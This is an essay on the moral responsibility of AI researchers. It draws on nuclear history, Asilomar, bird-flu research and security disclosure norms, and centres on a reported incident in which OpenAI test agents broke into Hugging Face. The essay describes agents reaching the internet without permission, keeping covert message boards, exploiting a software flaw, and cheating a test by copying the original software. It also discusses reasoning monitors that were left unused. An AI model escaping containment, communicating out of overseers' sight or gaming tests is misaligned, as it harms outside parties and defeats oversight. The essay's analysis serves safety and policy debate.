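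The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, so some of their figures are estimates. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that while drafting they considered how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Still, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the incident, and its own account is at least as damaging.

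### Who is responsible when nobody chose the harm?

OpenAI described the break-in as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true, but it doesn't excuse the company. Other people's free choices sometimes reduce a researcher's responsibility, but here no other person's choice came between OpenAI's test and the harm. Nobody can usefully blame or punish the agents, so if anyone was responsible, it was people at OpenAI.

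The closest parallels in nuclear history are accidents, not cases of misuse. In May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was holding two parts of a plutonium assembly apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, a chain reaction began, and he died nine days later. But plutonium doesn't look for a way past a barrier, so physicists could calculate a safe distance and rely on it. AI researchers can't check a barrier once and then trust it if the system behind it keeps testing it. When OpenAI finished rebuilding Artifactory on 8 July, the rebuild had wiped out the agents' earlier message board, and the agents set up a new one the same day.

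Hahn also had no influence over what the readers of his paper wanted to do, whereas the people who train a model partly determine what it will try to do. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score. Researchers who reward rule-breaking, even by mistake, contribute more directly to a model's later rule-breaking than Hahn did to the bombing of Hiroshima.

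A dog's owner is a better model for this kind of responsibility than a discoverer. Under an old rule of English and American law, the owner has to pay for a bite if he knew the dog was inclined to bite. OpenAI's staff had similar warnings. In late May one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test. In July agents reached the internet again, this time by a new route.

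OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the Artifactory failure in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. If so, the company as a whole had more reason to worry than the people making the decisions. In a large organisation, failing to pass on a warning can be negligence, and everyone who follows up only their own part of the problem can contribute to it. This was less of a problem for the physicists in 1939, because a few letters and cables could reach nearly everyone who mattered.

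California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the state wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta did report similar break-ins that summer, but a company can be negligent even when its whole industry is equally careless, as Learned Hand ruled in the case of the tugs without radios.

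OpenAI's own report supports much of the charge of negligence. The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Recklessness is harder to establish. OpenAI knew it was testing with reduced safeguards, but that proves recklessness only if someone also knew the agents were likely to get out.

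Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* attributes the incident to a failure of safeguards in a research setting, not to agents on the verge of taking over. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this, suggesting that the instructions and software around its public products could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave about seven. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

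The incident also doesn't fit Gibbons's account of how AI does harm, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use and no malicious person was involved. A government check before release would have come too late. Researchers therefore have a duty to take precautions during training and testing as well, and they need the authority to stop a test. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Szilard would have approved of this rule, because it requires staff to assume the worst until they know more.

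### Can a comparison teach through its differences?

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics point out, but she still thinks the comparison is useful. Nuclear deterrence theory gives people a vocabulary for describing competition over AI, even where that competition works differently. Failures of nuclear policy can serve as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union saw the American plan of 1946 as an attempt to preserve an American advantage, so a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI will probably fail too. Equally ambitious proposals for AI also look less absurd because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy. She also thinks it is worth learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for software.

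This is a good defence of using the analogy for policy. A government can take an idea from nuclear history and judge it on its merits, even if the two cases don't match closely. But a moral verdict on the physicist applies to the AI researcher only if their situations are alike in the respects that justified the verdict.

A difference between the two cases can still support a moral conclusion by removing an excuse. For example, Joliot could say that readers would need a huge industry to hurt anyone, an excuse unavailable to someone who publishes the weights of a dangerous model. But this argument requires first deciding what excused Joliot, and its conclusion then depends mostly on a general principle about care and foreseeable harm. The argument also doesn't show what the publisher should do instead.

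Policy lessons from fission are also limited because they rest on a single case, as Hatz acknowledges. Nobody can test whether Breit's committee would still have succeeded without the war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on more practical grounds. It grants that no analogy fits perfectly but relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. These intuitions make the comparison persuasive, but sharing them is not evidence that they are correct for AI. Familiarity may even keep researchers from looking for a closer precedent.

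### What biologists did

In 2004 an American expert committee argued that biology was too different from nuclear physics for the same controls to suit both. Pathogens reproduce, nobody can detect them from a distance, and many laboratories have legitimate uses for them. Model weights resemble pathogens in all these ways, though the most capable models are very expensive to make.

Evans thinks the committee dismissed nuclear history too quickly. He cites Joliot to show that one laboratory can defeat everyone else's self-censorship. He also thinks Joliot was unjustified, which is harsh given how many good reasons Joliot had to doubt the plan. But Evans doesn't want governments to have complete control over scientific information. He sees the dispute as more about who should control it than whether it should be controlled, and he wants the public to have a say. An AI researcher who followed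 his advice would explain the dangers of her work to the public as well as to her managers and the government.

Biologists addressed the risk of accidents in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between organisms. Leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend some experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume. According to David Resnik, in another chapter of the Rappert and Selgelid volume, they recommended that laboratories use physical barriers and organisms that could not survive outside, and hold off on experiments that were too risky. The government's health research agency issued rules the next year. Resnik calls the safety record since then excellent and considers the episode one of the best examples of scientists regulating themselves.

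Asilomar fits the Hugging Face incident better than the secrecy of 1940 does, because its organisers left out biological weapons and dealt with accidental escape. Under its approach, an AI researcher would have to estimate how dangerous a test might be before running it, use barriers to match, and postpone the test if no barrier is good enough. OpenAI says it is training models to stop when a task turns out to be broken or impossible. This may be a counterpart to the biologists' weakened organisms, because it might keep an agent harmless even if it got out.

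Many of the biologists depended on government grants, so the agency could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold money. AI companies pay for their own research, so they can ignore advice that a grant-holder would have to follow.

The bird-flu dispute of 2011–12 was about misuse. Two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had infected about 600 people since 1997 and killed more than half of them. An American advisory board recommended that journals omit key details, then reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. The government later froze funding for some experiments of this kind until 2017. But the researchers had already made the virus by the time the board saw the papers. An AI researcher should therefore ask for an outside opinion when she plans a dangerous project,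 while she can still change it easily.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, want AI researchers to adopt the review system that American biologists use. They concentrate on research that could directly threaten public health, the environment or national security, whoever uses it. They set aside the civil and military sense of dual use, which they associate with the Manhattan Project. They adapt seven categories of risky biological experiment to AI. For example, a category about making germs harder to detect becomes one about making a digital system's behaviour harder to detect.

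Their approach directs attention to particular experiments, which is more useful to a researcher than comparing herself with Oppenheimer. But they classify powerful generative AI research in general as research of concern. If nearly everything needs special review, reviewers will struggle to find the few projects that really need it. They themselves observe that nobody holds a kitchen knife's manufacturer responsible for stabbings, so the possibility of misuse alone is not enough.

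They also wrote in 2023 that people can regard AI systems as agents only "by projection". This remark is poor guidance for someone designing a test in 2026, whatever its philosophical merits, because the designer has to plan for systems that pursue goals and work together.

Review systems can also exist mostly in name. Resnik and his colleagues surveyed biomedical journals, and fewer than 8 percent of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. Some editors had never heard the term. AI companies don't need a journal to release a model, so a researcher who wants an outside review may have to arrange it herself.

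### How security researchers report flaws

Security researchers have a more settled routine for disclosing software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately and set a deadline, often 90 days. They publish the details once the maker has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed. The delay protects users, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

The routine works even when the secret doesn't last long. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He worked in secret with the main software makers, who released their repairs on the same day that July, and he asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them guessed the flaw within two weeks, but by then many organisations had installed the repair. Szilard could not have used this method in 1939, because fission is a physical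 property of uranium that nobody could change.

AI researchers can often report a flaw privately before they publish it. Someone who discovers a way to make a company's model ignore its safety training, for example, can tell the company and give it time to respond. But this works only if a person knows about the discovery. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory on 26 June, and the company had notified the software's maker by 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. A researcher who lets thousands of agents search for flaws needs a way to notice what they find, or she can't report it.

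The method is much less useful for an open-weight model. Its maker can release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copies. If a researcher finds that such a model gives real help with making a nerve agent, a 90-day delay won't lead to a repair of those copies. She should tell the maker anyway, because it may be about to release a more capable model with the same fault.
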